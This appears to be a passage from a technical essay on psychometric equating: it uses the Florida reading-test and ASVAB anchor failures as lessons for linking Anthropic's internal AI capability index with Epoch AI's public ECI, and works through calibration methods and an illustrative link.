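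The committee was mainly concerned with individual students. Group averages are a more modest target, and Reardon, Kalogrides and Ho (2018), in *Validation methods for aggregate-level test scale linking*, showed that linking them can work quite well. They wanted to compare the average scores of school districts in different states. NAEP gives an average and a standard deviation for each state, so they placed each district relative to its own state:

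linked average = state's NAEP average + (district's distance from the state average ÷ √reliability) × state's NAEP standard deviation.

The distance is in standard deviations on the state test. For example, suppose a district is half a standard deviation above its state's average on a test with a reliability of 0.9, and the state's NAEP average is 240 with a standard deviation of 35. The district's linked average is 240 + (0.5 ÷ 0.95) × 35, or about 258.

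The work is persuasive because some of the linked averages could be checked against real scores. NAEP publishes separate averages for up to 20 large urban districts, and the link didn't use them. The linked averages had a correlation of 0.95 with these scores. The typical error was about 4 points on the NAEP scale, and the link put these districts 1.8 points too high on average, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Some of the largest errors were for Atlanta in 2009, when there was systematic cheating on the state test. After investigators exposed the cheating, the city's errors shrank to the size of other districts'. Reardon and colleagues also compared the linked averages with a commercial test that thousands of districts use, and found a correlation of 0.93.

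They consider the link good enough for studying broad national patterns, but not for ranking districts in different states whose averages are close. Bolt (2021), in a *Commentary* on the published version, agrees that the studies give preliminary support for research use. Moses is more cautious. He and Dorans found that conversions between districts' average scores on two tests differed from state to state even where the correlation was 0.98 or higher, so a high correlation doesn't establish population invariance.

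It doesn't establish agreement about progress either. The 2018 paper could not determine whether the link measures changes over time accurately, because the urban districts' NAEP trends differed too little from one another. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) tested this for whole states, using 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic. After correction for measurement error, changes on the state tests and on NAEP had a correlation of only 0.47, or 0.61 for the years since 2015. The state tests also showed about 0.05 standard deviations more improvement every two years than NAEP did.

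The low correlations may be partly due to errors in how states equate their own tests from year to year. States rarely publish these errors. Under the largest error that Reardon, Ho and Min considered plausible, the figure of 0.61 rises to 0.87. Scores on state tests still improve faster under every assumption they tried. Possible causes include coaching for the test and students' real progress in the material their states teach.

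This result is the more relevant one for the AI indices because the argument about acceleration concerns changes in scores. Two measures can rank schools or states similarly but give quite different estimates of how fast they are improving.

### How the AECI and the ECI measure up

Anthropic does not suggest that the two indices are interchangeable. It changed the naming in the Claude Mythos Preview card one day after publication to distinguish its internal version from the public leaderboard. Comparing the two indices against the requirements for equating shows how far apart they are.

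The two indices probably measure similar but not identical constructs, because most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal. If those benchmarks lean toward coding, a model that improves most at coding will rise faster on the AECI, just as North's students do better on the exam with more mathematics. The indices also differ in testing conditions, such as how they treat effort settings.

Reliability is harder to judge, because it depends on which models are being compared. Anthropic's 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 implies an error with a standard deviation of roughly 2.75 points, and the true figure is probably higher. The real capabilities of models released over several years might have a standard deviation of 10 points, which would give a reliability of 10² ÷ (10² + 2.75²), or 0.93. For a few recent models with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same calculation gives 0.35. Even if the two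 indices were equally reliable across all language models to date, neither would reliably distinguish the newest ones from each other.

Symmetry is the one requirement that an analyst can guarantee, by matching averages and spreads and not using prediction.

Equity fails at least at the top of the scale. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's April fit were too easy for Mythos Preview, so chance affected its score more than an older model's, and nothing ensures that the ECI loses precision at the same point. Another problem is that a lab chooses which internal benchmarks to build and track, like a California district choosing its own test. This can be a problem even without bad faith, because teams naturally build benchmarks for the abilities they are trying to improve.

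Population invariance is doubtful because so little data connects Anthropic's internal results to other developers' models. A conversion that fits Claude models may be wrong for GPT models, though published scores can help test this.

The two indices could therefore support at most a concordance. Calibration would require both to measure one ability, and an outsider would also need the internal benchmark scores, which Anthropic does not publish. A concordance needs only similar tests and enough models with scores on both, and it would hold only for models like those. With one, people could say roughly what ECI score Claude models with a given AECI score have usually had, but they could not treat a converted score as if Epoch AI had tested the model. If the correlation among the models in question fell below about 0.87, projection would be better.

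A weakness of the test is that its threshold would be easy to pass. Almost any two indices of AI capability will correlate highly over several years, because newer models score higher on both. The scores below are invented, for five models released at equal intervals.

| Model | Private index | Public index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 135 | 137 |
| 3 | 140 | 144 |
| 4 | 150 | 151 |
| 5 | 160 | 158 |

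The private and public scores have a correlation of 0.98, far above the minimum for a concordance. Converting the private scores by matching averages and spreads puts each one within three points of its public counterpart. Yet the private index rises by 5 points per release up to the third model and by 10 after it, while the public index rises by 7 throughout.

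## Anchors: the benchmarks or models that both scales share

Linking two scales requires something they share, called an anchor. For two exams, the anchor may be a set of questions that appears on both or a group of people who took both. For the AECI and the ECI, it may be a benchmark that counts toward both indices or a model with a score on each. If the anchor changes between uses, the link becomes inaccurate, and so does every score that depends on it.

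### Four ways to collect the data

In the simplest design, a single group takes both forms, so any difference between the average scores must come from the forms or the order in which people took them. Everyone takes the same form second, when they are more tired or have had more practice, so examiners often give half the group form A first and the other half form B first. Moses lists this as the counterbalanced design.

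With random groups, each person takes only one form. An examiner who hands out forms A and B alternately in a large hall gets two groups of nearly equal ability, so the difference in averages again reflects the forms. The groups must be large to keep chance differences in ability small. If scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance difference between the averages of two groups has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points with 1,000 people in each group and about 2.5 points with 20.

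Neither design suits an annual exam, because this year's students never took last year's form and may be better or worse than last year's students. Exam boards therefore put some of the same questions on both forms. Moses calls this the NEAT design, short for nonequivalent groups with anchor test.

Two exams may also share some test takers but no questions, as the SAT and the ACT do.

AI models would be ideal for the single-group design, because fatigue and earlier tests don't affect a model that is no longer in training. It can be run on any number of benchmarks in any order. But Epoch AI cannot run Anthropic's internal benchmarks. A random-groups design isn't possible either, because there are too few models and nobody assigns them to benchmarks at random. The remaining option is to link the scales through an anchor. Anthropic's own fit uses both shared benchmarks and shared models. Outsiders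 mostly see finished index scores, so they can use only the shared models.

### Separating a harder test from a weaker group

Suppose last year's students averaged 28 out of 40 on form A, and this year's students averaged 24 out of 40 on form B. Form B may be harder, this year's students may be weaker, or both may be true. Suppose both groups also answered the same 10 anchor questions, a miniature version of the whole exam, and last year's students averaged 7.0 on them. A full form is four times as long as the anchor, so a difference of half a point on the anchor corresponds to two points on the form.

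| This year's anchor average | Points lost because the group is weaker | Points lost because form B is harder | Form A equivalent of 24 on form B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| 6.5 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| 6.0 | 4 | 0 | 24 |

If both groups did equally well on the anchor, they are equally able, so form B must be four points harder. If this year's group scored one point lower on the anchor, its lower ability explains the whole four-point difference, and the forms are equally hard.

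Nothing in the calculation shows that the anchor has become easier. Say this year's average on the anchor should have been 6.5 but was 6.8 because the questions came earlier in the booklet, when students were fresher. The group now looks only 0.8 points weaker, so form B looks 3.2 points harder, and a 24 converts to 27.2 instead of 26. Everyone gains 1.2 points, including any students who never saw the anchor questions.

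### Rules for choosing and protecting an anchor

Exam boards follow several rules to prevent errors of this kind. *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3* (Geisinger, Foley and colleagues, 2007) contains many of them. Florida commissioned the review from the Buros Center for Testing after the state's anchor seemed to have failed.

An anchor should be long, because single questions can become easier or harder by accident, for instance when the subject of a reading passage turns up in the news. If such accidents typically move a question by 5 percentage points, the average of 5 questions moves by about 2.2 points and the average of 20 by about 1.1. This assumes that the accidents are independent, which is doubtful on a reading test, where seven questions may depend on one passage. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 20 questions, or a fifth of the test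 if that is more. Geisinger and colleagues also recommend that at least 5,000 people answer each question. About 2,700 students answered each of Florida's.

The anchor should also match the whole test in content and difficulty, since groups rarely differ by the same amount in every topic. If this year's students are better at algebra but no better at geometry, an anchor of algebra questions will exaggerate their progress and make the new form look harder than it was.

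The wording of the questions, their place in the booklet and the testing conditions should stay the same. Small details can matter, especially on speeded tests, where candidates answer as many easy questions as they can in a limited time. The Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), the American military's entrance test, included a section with 50 arithmetic problems to solve in three minutes. When the military tested a national sample of young people in 1980, the results on the speeded sections looked odd. Wegner and Ree (1985), in *Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery*, traced the problem to an answer sheet that differed from the usual one. According to Maier and Hiatt (1986), in *Evaluating the Appropriateness of the Numerical Operations and Math Knowledge Subtests*, the arithmetic section alone had by then required two adjustments to the score scale.

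Anchor questions have to stay secret because exam boards reuse them. If they leak, students get more of them right without being more able, just as they do when a question is moved earlier in the test. In 2004, Florida stopped counting anchor questions toward students' scores, which let the state publish the scored questions without revealing the anchor. Geisinger and colleagues suggest retiring anchor questions after three uses.

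Keeping the anchor secret conflicts somewhat with keeping it in the same position. If it were always the second passage in the booklet, teachers would soon know. One state lets a question move by up to 10 places a year, but Geisinger and colleagues are uneasy even about that, because the moves could add up to 30 places over three years.

Analysts screen the anchor by comparing how much each question's difficulty has changed. If nineteen questions became 2 percentage points easier and the twentieth became 15 points easier, the twentieth has probably leaked or changed in some other way, so analysts drop it. They cannot use this comparison to detect a change that affects all the questions equally, because it would look the same as an improvement in the students.

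### Florida's third-grade reading test

Florida screened its anchor questions in this way and still reported an implausible jump in 2006. The Florida Department of Education's *Reading Scores Statewide Comparison for 2001 to 2007* (2007) gives the results for about 200,000 third graders each year.

| | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proficient readers | 67% | 75% | 69% |
| Readers at the lowest of five levels | 20% | 14% | 19% |
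| Average score | 305 | 313 | 309 |

In the years before, the share of proficient readers had risen by one to three points a year. According to Cech (2007), officials found the mistake only in May 2007, while trying to explain that year's drop.

Florida printed about 30 versions of the test. All of them had the same scored questions, and most used the remaining space to try out new ones. A few instead carried passages from earlier years, which served as the anchor. Only about 5% of students answered any anchor questions.

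In 2006 the anchor questions came 19.4 places earlier in the booklet, on average, than at their previous use. In 2007 they came 4.6 places earlier. Geisinger and colleagues compared each question's move with the change in its share of right answers and found a correlation of 0.58 between moving forward and becoming easier. Third graders had presumably been less tired when they reached the questions. The equating procedure counted the extra right answers as better reading and raised scores across the state. (Changes in the order and timing of questions also lay behind an implausible fall in national reading scores in 1986.)

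Geisinger and colleagues call the placement of the anchor "by far the most likely explanation" for Florida's jump. They also simulated the test 100 times, assuming that the true share of proficient readers had risen by 2 percentage points. Chance alone gave the measured change a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The measured share rose by more than 8 points in 11 simulations and fell in 28, so a jump like Florida's could happen by luck about one time in ten. Placement is still the better explanation, because luck would not explain why the questions that moved furthest forward tended to gain the most.

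Another simulation shows a risk of linking scales through only a few test takers. Students in the equating sample improved by 4 points, while the state as a whole actually improved by 2. The measured improvement for the whole state averaged 4 points, even though the sample contained only about 4% of the students.

Some schools used the test to decide which children moved up to fourth grade. If the share of children at the lowest level had stayed at 20% in 2006, about 12,000 more children would have been at that level. Some of them had improved, but others probably moved up on an inflated score. The state also graded schools partly on how much their students gained in a year, and a child whose 2006 score was too high would seem to have learned less by 2007 than they actually had. The Florida Department of Education acknowledged in its *Notice of Emergency Rule* that the 2006 test "was not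 correctly equated."

Florida and its contractors repeatedly tried and failed to equate the 2006 test in other ways, and no formula existed to correct for the new positions. Geisinger and colleagues therefore advised against rescoring the test.

### The American military's entrance test

The error in the ASVAB was larger and lasted almost five years. The military reported recruits' general ability as a percentile relative to the men serving at the end of 1944. It sorted the percentiles into categories, from I at the top to V at the bottom, and limited the number of recruits from Category IV, roughly the 10th to 30th percentiles. On January 1, 1976, all the services began using two new forms of the test, which needed a table for converting the number of right answers into a percentile. The military calls creating this table "norming."

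The ASVAB Working Group's *History of the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) 1974-1980* (1980), written by the officers and psychologists responsible for the test, describes how this happened. Senior officials had set a deadline and resisted delays, so the data collection and analysis took place under great pressure in October and November 1975. About 1,500 people took each form, but after the analysts balanced the sample across levels of ability, 530 remained for one form and 460 for the other.

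The analysts also used two different anchors. Recruits at training centers took an older version of the ASVAB alongside the new one. But recruits had already passed an entrance test, so the analysts needed applicants to cover the bottom of the scale. The applicants' anchor was an Army test they already had to take to enlist, which saved the time of giving them another.

This arrangement alone could have made the bottom of the new scale too generous. Applicants had good reason to do their best on the Army test but little reason to try hard on an experimental one. Anyone a recruiter had coached for the Army test would also have had an advantage on it. In either case, the table would match a low score on the new test to a fairly high percentile. Army researchers also suspected that some administrators had allowed too little time on parts of the new test, which would bias the table in the same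 direction. The Working Group did not settle on a cause.

By April 1976 the services were seeing more recruits in the top categories. The Air Force's laboratory proposed a table with stricter standards at every level. The Navy thought this table was too strict, and the Army saw little need for any change. A Marine Corps study of 3,300 recruits found the scores were too high throughout the range. In September the services adopted a table that a later study for the Marine Corps called "a negotiated position between divergent analyses." It corrected the top of the scale and left the bottom almost unchanged.

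One argument for leaving the bottom of the scale unchanged was that the Army's recruits fell into the categories in much the same proportions in the six months before the new test was introduced as in the six months after. This is a random-groups comparison, but the recruits were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The draft had ended in 1973, and the volunteers could easily have been changing from one half-year to the next. Without an anchor, there is no way to distinguish a weaker group whose scores the conversion table inflates from an unchanged group with an accurate table, because both can produce the same percentages.

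The Defense Department reported that about 6% of its recruits were in Category IV, but *Scaling Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) Form 8AX* (Maier and Grafton, 1981) put the figure at about 30% with a correct table. CNA, the research organization that did the Marine Corps studies, gives its account in *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery*. The scores had suggested that the latest recruits were the brightest ever, while drill instructors found them slow. According to CNA, low scorers had received percentiles 15 to 17 points too high, and the services had taken in about 360,000 people whose true scores should have made them ineligible. CNA has an interest in the story, but later Army and Air Force studies also found that low scores were inflated, though their estimates of the inflation differed.

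Replication ended the dispute. In 1979 CNA gave Marine recruits both the current test and a form that all the services had used from 1960 to 1973. CNA found an error so large that the Working Group wanted other studies to confirm it before changing anything. For the new forms of October 1980, three separate studies produced conversion tables, instead of the usual one. The studies used applicants, new recruits and high school students, and their tables agreed closely between the 10th and 30th percentiles, where the services make most of their decisions.

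Congress then limited Category IV to 20% of recruits and required those recruits to have high school diplomas, as CNA records elsewhere. The old scores stayed in the databases. Mayberry and Hiatt (1992) warned in *Computing AFQT Scores From Historical Data* that recorded scores from different periods were not directly comparable, because of this error and several later changes to the test. Researchers had to recompute every score from the number of right answers in each section, because adjusting the recorded percentiles would not help. They could do this only where somebody had kept those numbers.

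### When a benchmark is the same anchor

A benchmark that appears under one name in both indices may still be two different tests. The conditions below can all change a model's score without any change in the model. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

| What has to match | How a mismatch changes the score |
|---|---|
| Version | Corrected or replaced questions make the benchmark easier or harder |
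| Tools | A model that can run code or search the web solves problems it would otherwise miss |
| Effort setting | A model that reasons for longer usually does better |
| Token budget | A low limit cuts off long attempts before the answer |
| Grading | A strict marker rejects answers that a lenient one accepts |

Published scores often mix these conditions. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic took most of its figures for other companies' models from those companies or from public leaderboards, and ran only some of the tests itself. The recorded conditions can also be wrong. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected it to say that Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark at "high" effort, not "max."

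Hardware can also affect scores. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small language model, and the score is how many times faster the code runs. When Anthropic reran this test on fixed processors, the published scores changed by between −0.5% and +59%. Because the changes were unequal, two models with the same published score could differ by a factor of 1.6, whereas a uniform change would have preserved the ratios between models. Anthropic controlled both the test and the models, and an anchor shared by two organizations can go wrong in more ways.

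A mismatch does more damage when the model is close to the maximum score. Suppose extra tools add five percentage points to a model's score on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08 on the ECI. Under the logistic formula, going from 50% to 55% corresponds to 2.5 points of capability, while going from 90% to 95% corresponds to 9.3 points, almost half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The other benchmarks in the fit would dilute the error, but only slightly if just a handful of them connect the public and private results.

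Benchmarks that are too easy for the newest models make poor anchors for them. Exam boards spread their anchor questions over the whole range of difficulty for the same reason. Old benchmarks can still link older models reliably, but comparing recent progress requires anchors that the best models often fail.

### Leaked questions and substitute answers

Public benchmarks don't meet the secrecy requirement. Anthropic trains its models partly on public text from the internet. It filters this text, but benchmark questions that have been translated or discussed on a forum can be hard to recognize. A model with web access can also look for answers during the test, so Anthropic used a blocklist when it tested its models on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of expert-level questions.

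Leaks tend to help newer models more, because questions have had longer to spread by the time those models are trained. In a fit that combines public and private benchmarks, the leaked public scores make the newer models look more capable than they are. Their private benchmark results are then low for their estimated capability, so the fit overestimates how difficult the private benchmarks are. A later model that took only the private benchmarks would also get too high a capability score, just as Florida's error affected students who had never seen an anchor question. Screening would expose one leaked benchmark among many sound ones, but if most public benchmarks have leaked to a similar extent, only fresh questions can reveal the problem.

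A model used as an anchor also has to be the same on both scales. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and frontier AI development trigger Fable 5's stricter safeguards. When that happens in Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests.

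On a hypothetical biology benchmark with 100 questions, Mythos 5 gets 80 right. If the safeguards hand 30 of the questions to Opus 4.8, and it gets 15 of them right where Mythos 5 would have got 24, Fable 5 scores 71, which doesn't describe either model. The score also depends on how the tester reached the model, because requests through Anthropic's API do not switch to Opus 4.8 by default. The safeguards can also change, and Anthropic revised those for frontier AI development within two days of publishing the card.

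Most outsiders could test only Fable 5, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to only a few partners. But the AECI of 161.3 that Anthropic published in July is for Mythos 5. Pairing it with a public score for Fable 5 would treat the two as interchangeable. The pairing is safer if the public score covers only subjects that don't trigger the safeguards, where Anthropic found the two broadly comparable.

### Who could hold a secret anchor

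The best anchor would be a set of unpublished benchmarks that one organization runs, under the same conditions, on Anthropic's models and everyone else's. Anthropic is a poor choice to run them because its teams could unintentionally build models around the questions, and its competitors would have to trust it with their models. Epoch AI already tests many developers' models under consistent conditions, but it would need access to models that are not yet public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has some experience with restricted models because it tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic's June card.

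METR has come closest, having received scores on 212 benchmarks for Claude Mythos 5.1 and other Claude models. Those scores are enough to refit a private index and measure how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks, but they cannot connect Claude models to other developers' models. For that, METR would have to run the same benchmarks on other developers' models, or run its own benchmarks on all of them.

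Even an independent holder would find it hard to keep the questions secret, because a model normally runs on its developer's computers, so the company under test receives every question. The company could promise to delete the questions, or the holder could run the test in a sealed system that the company's staff cannot read. Both options require some trust, and the second takes more work.

The holder would also use up questions quickly. Anthropic published six cards for major models between April and November 2026. If the holder retired questions after three uses, as Geisinger and colleagues suggest for schools, a set first used in April would have been retired by July, even if the holder tested no other company's models. The holder would need a large reserve of questions and would have to replace them a few at a time, so that each new set overlapped with the last.

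The military's experience is also a reason to have more than one team do the calculation. Anthropic could give a second group the scores that METR received, along with the version, tools, effort setting, token budget and grading method used for each score. It could do this now without revealing any questions.

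## Calculating a link between the two indices

Two indices that use the same logistic formula differ by an unknown stretch k and an unknown shift m, so a link between them has the form

public score = k × private score + m.

Testing specialists have several ways to find k and m from an anchor, or to do without them. The simplest method needs only finished scores, which are nearly all that outsiders have for the AECI. The others need the details of each benchmark or the scores used to calculate the index.

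### Matching averages and spreads

The mean–sigma method gives the anchor the same average and the same standard deviation (sigma) on both scales:

k = public standard deviation ÷ private standard deviation

m = public average − k × private average

Suppose a private and a public index share three benchmarks.

| Shared benchmark | Difficulty on the private scale | Difficulty on the public scale |
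|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 138 |
| B | 150 | 150 |
| C | 160 | 162 |

Both averages are 150. The standard deviations are 8.2 and 9.8, so k is 1.2 and m is 150 − 1.2 × 150 = −30. A model with a private score of 155 converts to 156.

The method assumes every difficulty estimate is correct. Suppose too few models had done well on benchmark C to show how hard it is, and the public fit had put it at 174. Then k would be 1.83, the same model would convert to 163, and every gap between two models would grow by 53%.

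Random errors in the difficulties distort k even when no single benchmark is badly wrong, because they add to the spread. If the difficulties have a true standard deviation of 10 on both scales, and errors with a standard deviation of 5 affect only the public ones, the public standard deviation becomes √(10² + 5²) = 11.2 and k comes out 12% too high. Also, because standard deviations are never negative, mean–sigma produces an increasing link even when the two scales put the anchors in opposite orders, so the analyst has to check the order separately.

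The anchor can also be a set of shared models, with their capabilities used in place of question difficulties. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, linked scales this way using more than 3,000 language models. They wanted to estimate the difficulty, slope and guessing parameter of every question in five benchmarks, but the computation needed for a full fit grows with the cube of the number of questions. They therefore divided the questions into sets of at least 100 and fitted each set separately. For a benchmark of 5,600 questions, using 56 sets of 100 would reduce the computation by a factor of about 3,100.

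Each of these fits had its own zero and unit. Because every model had answered every question, Li and colleagues could use the whole population of models as the anchor and put the sets on one scale with the mean–sigma method. They then built a test that picks each question based on the model's earlier answers. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, ability estimates from 41 questions differed from those based on all 5,600 by an average of 0.157, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3. Agreement this close would be hard to achieve if the links between the sets were bad.

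These were unusually good conditions because all the sets came from the same benchmark and thousands of models had taken every set. If each model's capability has an independent error of 2.5 points, the average of 3,000 models has an error of about 0.05 points, compared with 1.4 points for the average of three.

### Matching the curves

Martha Stocking and Frederic Lord proposed in 1983 to match the curves that relate ability to expected score, instead of the difficulties alone. For each shared benchmark j, let a and D be the slope and difficulty on the public scale, let a′ and D′ be those on the private scale, and let P be the logistic formula for the expected score. The analyst looks for the k and m that make

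F(k, m) = Σ over C of [ Σ over j of P(C; a, D) − Σ over j of P(C; a′/k, kD′ + m) ]²

as small as possible. In practice, a computer starts with a guess for k and m and converts the private difficulties and slopes to the public scale. It adds up the expected scores on all the shared benchmarks for a model at 120, at 121 and so on, does the same with the public values, and squares the differences. Then it adjusts k and m until the total stops falling.

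The advantage shows on a very hard benchmark. Suppose the public fit gives it a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.10, while the converted private values are 190 and 0.08.

| Capability | Expected score, public values | Expected score, converted private values |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 150 | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| 160 | 11.9% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 88.1% | 69.0% |

Mean–sigma would count the ten-point disagreement about difficulty in full. The disagreement would barely affect Stocking–Lord if the analyst compared the curves between 140 and 160, because no model in that range does well enough for the difference to matter. But the two curves differ by 19 percentage points at a capability of 200, as the last row shows, so a link that works for today's models could fail for much better ones.

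Adding up the benchmarks also lets errors in opposite directions cancel. A variant named after Tomokazu Haebara prevents this by comparing the curves one benchmark at a time.

Both versions need the slope and difficulty of every shared benchmark on both scales. Outsiders can estimate the private values only for the benchmarks in Anthropic's April chart. The AECI has gone through several refits since then, so a link calculated from that chart would apply only to the April scores.

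### Fitting everything together

In joint calibration, also called concurrent calibration, the analyst puts all the scores from both sides into one grid, leaves the missing cells blank and fits the formula once, without calculating k and m separately. Anthropic builds the AECI this way. The method uses all the available information, but it requires the underlying scores from both sides and assumes that a shared benchmark has the same difficulty and slope on both. If Anthropic ran a benchmark with better tools than Epoch AI did, the fitted difficulty would fall between the two setups' difficulties, and the remaining difference would raise the Claude models' estimated capability.

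A joint fit also changes old scores whenever new data come in. Between July and September 1, Anthropic went from 40 to 64 benchmarks for Claude Opus 5, and the model's score fell by 1.4 points. For Claude Mythos 5, it went from 67 to 97 benchmarks, and the score fell by 1.8 points.

### Keeping the old values fixed

Fixed-parameter calibration prevents such shifts. The analyst keeps the difficulties and slopes of the old benchmarks as they are and estimates only the new ones. For example, ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 on the ECI. A model that scores 72% on it has a capability of

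145.4 + ln(0.72 ÷ 0.28) ÷ 0.21 = 149.9,

or about 150. Suppose a model at 155 is also available, and a new benchmark comes out on which the two models score 40% and 60%. The new benchmark's difficulty must lie halfway between them, at 152.5. The logistic formula then gives a slope of 2 × ln(1.5) ÷ 5 = 0.16. Neither model's capability has changed, and nobody has to run an old benchmark again.

The drawback is that any error in the old values remains. If the true difficulty of ARC-AGI were 148.4, both models and the new benchmark would be three points too low, at least when nothing else constrains their values. Such errors can build up over many rounds. The method also needs models that have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, and the old ones must not be too easy for them.

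In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues compared fixed-parameter with joint calibration on two collections of results, one covering 395 models and six benchmarks, and the other 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. They added the benchmarks (or subjects) one at a time in random order, keeping a small set of anchor questions from each. They then used a model's answers to the anchor questions to predict its score on the whole benchmark, and compared this method with averaging the model's results on randomly chosen questions.

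With 100 anchor questions per benchmark, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the errors did not grow noticeably as the collection got larger. The predicted rankings were also close to the real ones. The table gives the rank correlation for each of the six benchmarks, and a correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

| Questions per benchmark | Random questions | Joint calibration | Fixed-parameter calibration |
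|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Keeping the old values fixed therefore barely reduced accuracy. The choice of anchor questions mattered more. Habba and colleagues grouped similar questions and took a typical one from each group. When they instead took the questions with the steepest curves, the errors were much larger because those questions covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

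On the six benchmarks, the results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100, although 25 were enough for MMLU. Anthropic's April fit had about 300 models, but most came from Epoch AI's data and so probably had few internal scores. The random order also makes the experiment easier than real life, where new benchmarks tend to be harder than old ones. The experiment shows that fixed values can work when old and new benchmarks overlap in difficulty, but not how well an easy old benchmark can anchor a very hard new one.

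### Cambridge's comparison of 69 techniques

People who invent linking techniques usually test them on simulated data or on one or two real exams. *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) compared 69 techniques on 1,000 real exams. Benton and Carroll work for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which had the answers to every question because it manages three exam boards.

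Each exam had at least 5,000 candidates. Benton and Carroll divided each exam's questions into two shorter forms that shared between 18% and 40% of their questions. Every candidate had answered both forms, so the full data showed which scores on the two forms corresponded. They then tested each technique using only one group's answers to the first form and another group's answers to the second, with 50 to 2,000 candidates in a group. In some runs the groups were equally able, and in others they differed in ability as much as the design allowed. The error was the average distance between the technique's conversion and the one from the full data.

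No technique was best in every case. With 100 candidates or fewer per form, the best results came from a Rasch model, which assumes that all questions have equally steep curves, and from a simple new technique that Benton and Carroll had devised. With 500 or more candidates, IRT models with a separate slope for each question did best when the groups differed in ability, but matching smoothed percentiles was better when the groups were equally able. Estimating a separate slope for each question apparently helps only when there are enough test takers.

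The differences were often small, and IRT techniques held up even when the model fitted the data rather badly. Benton and Carroll suggest the Rasch model as a good default, ideally with joint calibration. They would drop some techniques, including identity equating, which leaves every score unchanged. Reading an AECI of 160 as an ECI of 160 is an example of identity equating.

The study is less reassuring for AI indices than for exam boards. Its two forms always came from the same exam, so they measured the same thing, and even its smallest groups had 50 candidates. Only a handful of models have published scores on both the AECI and the ECI, so the choice of models is likely to matter more than the choice of technique.

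### A link from published scores

The link below only illustrates what can be calculated from the published scores. Neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI endorses it, and Anthropic warns against such comparisons. The link uses the scores Anthropic published on September 1, 2026, and the ECI scores Epoch AI used in an analysis of the same date.

| Model | AECI (95% interval) | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
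| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 (fixed) | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 (157.35 to 167.11) | 161.59 (158.91 to 164.69) |
| Claude Mythos 5 (AECI), Claude Fable 5 (ECI) | 159.46 (156.30 to 165.46) | 162.48 (159.33 to 165.76) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 (158.20 to 169.00) | Not listed |

The aim is to estimate the missing ECI score for Mythos 5.1. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 on both scales, a straight line through it needs only one more model:

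ECI equivalent = 130 + k × (AECI − 130).

Opus 5 is 30.73 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AECI and 31.59 points above it on the ECI, so k is 31.59 ÷ 30.73 = 1.028. Mythos 5.1 is 31.98 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AECI, which gives an ECI of 130 + 1.028 × 31.98, or about 162.9.

The line through Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, has a k of 32.48 ÷ 29.46 = 1.103 and gives an estimate of about 165.3 for Mythos 5.1. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the 2.4-point gap between the two estimates equals about two months of progress.

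Mean–sigma with all three anchors gives a value in between, 164.0. If Anthropic also fixes GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI does, another possible link is the line through the two fixed models. This line leaves every score unchanged, so Mythos 5.1 would stay at 162.0. Including this estimate would widen the range to almost three months of progress.

### The reversed ranking

The two indices rank the recent models in opposite orders. Opus 5 is 1.27 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI, and 0.89 points behind Fable 5 on the ECI. No increasing link, whatever its shape, can reproduce both orders, because it always gives the higher converted score to the model with the higher original score. A straight line through just these two models slopes downward, so a model would lose 0.7 ECI points for every AECI point it gained.

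Chance could easily be responsible, because the intervals for the two models overlap almost completely on both indices. A difference of about one point on either index is weak evidence, even allowing for errors that the two models share.

Fable 5's safeguards are an unlikely explanation, because they tend to lower its score. Without them, the model would probably be even further ahead of Opus 5 on the ECI.

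More plausibly, the indices measure different things, and Epoch AI's own scores show how that can reverse a ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. If Opus 5 is relatively strong on the work that Anthropic's internal benchmarks cover, it could lead on the AECI and trail on the ECI without an error in either index.

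### More pairs of scores

Fable 5.1 also provides a test of the link, because it is the same model as Mythos 5.1. Lee reports a score of 164, which lies between the two estimates of 162.9 and 165.3. But the public scale had moved in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.06 in the September data and 162 in Lee's article. If the whole top of the scale rose by about a point, Fable 5.1 would have scored roughly 163 in September, which is closer to the estimate through Opus 5 (162.9). This test is weak, because the ECI score of a model at this level is uncertain by about three points in either direction.

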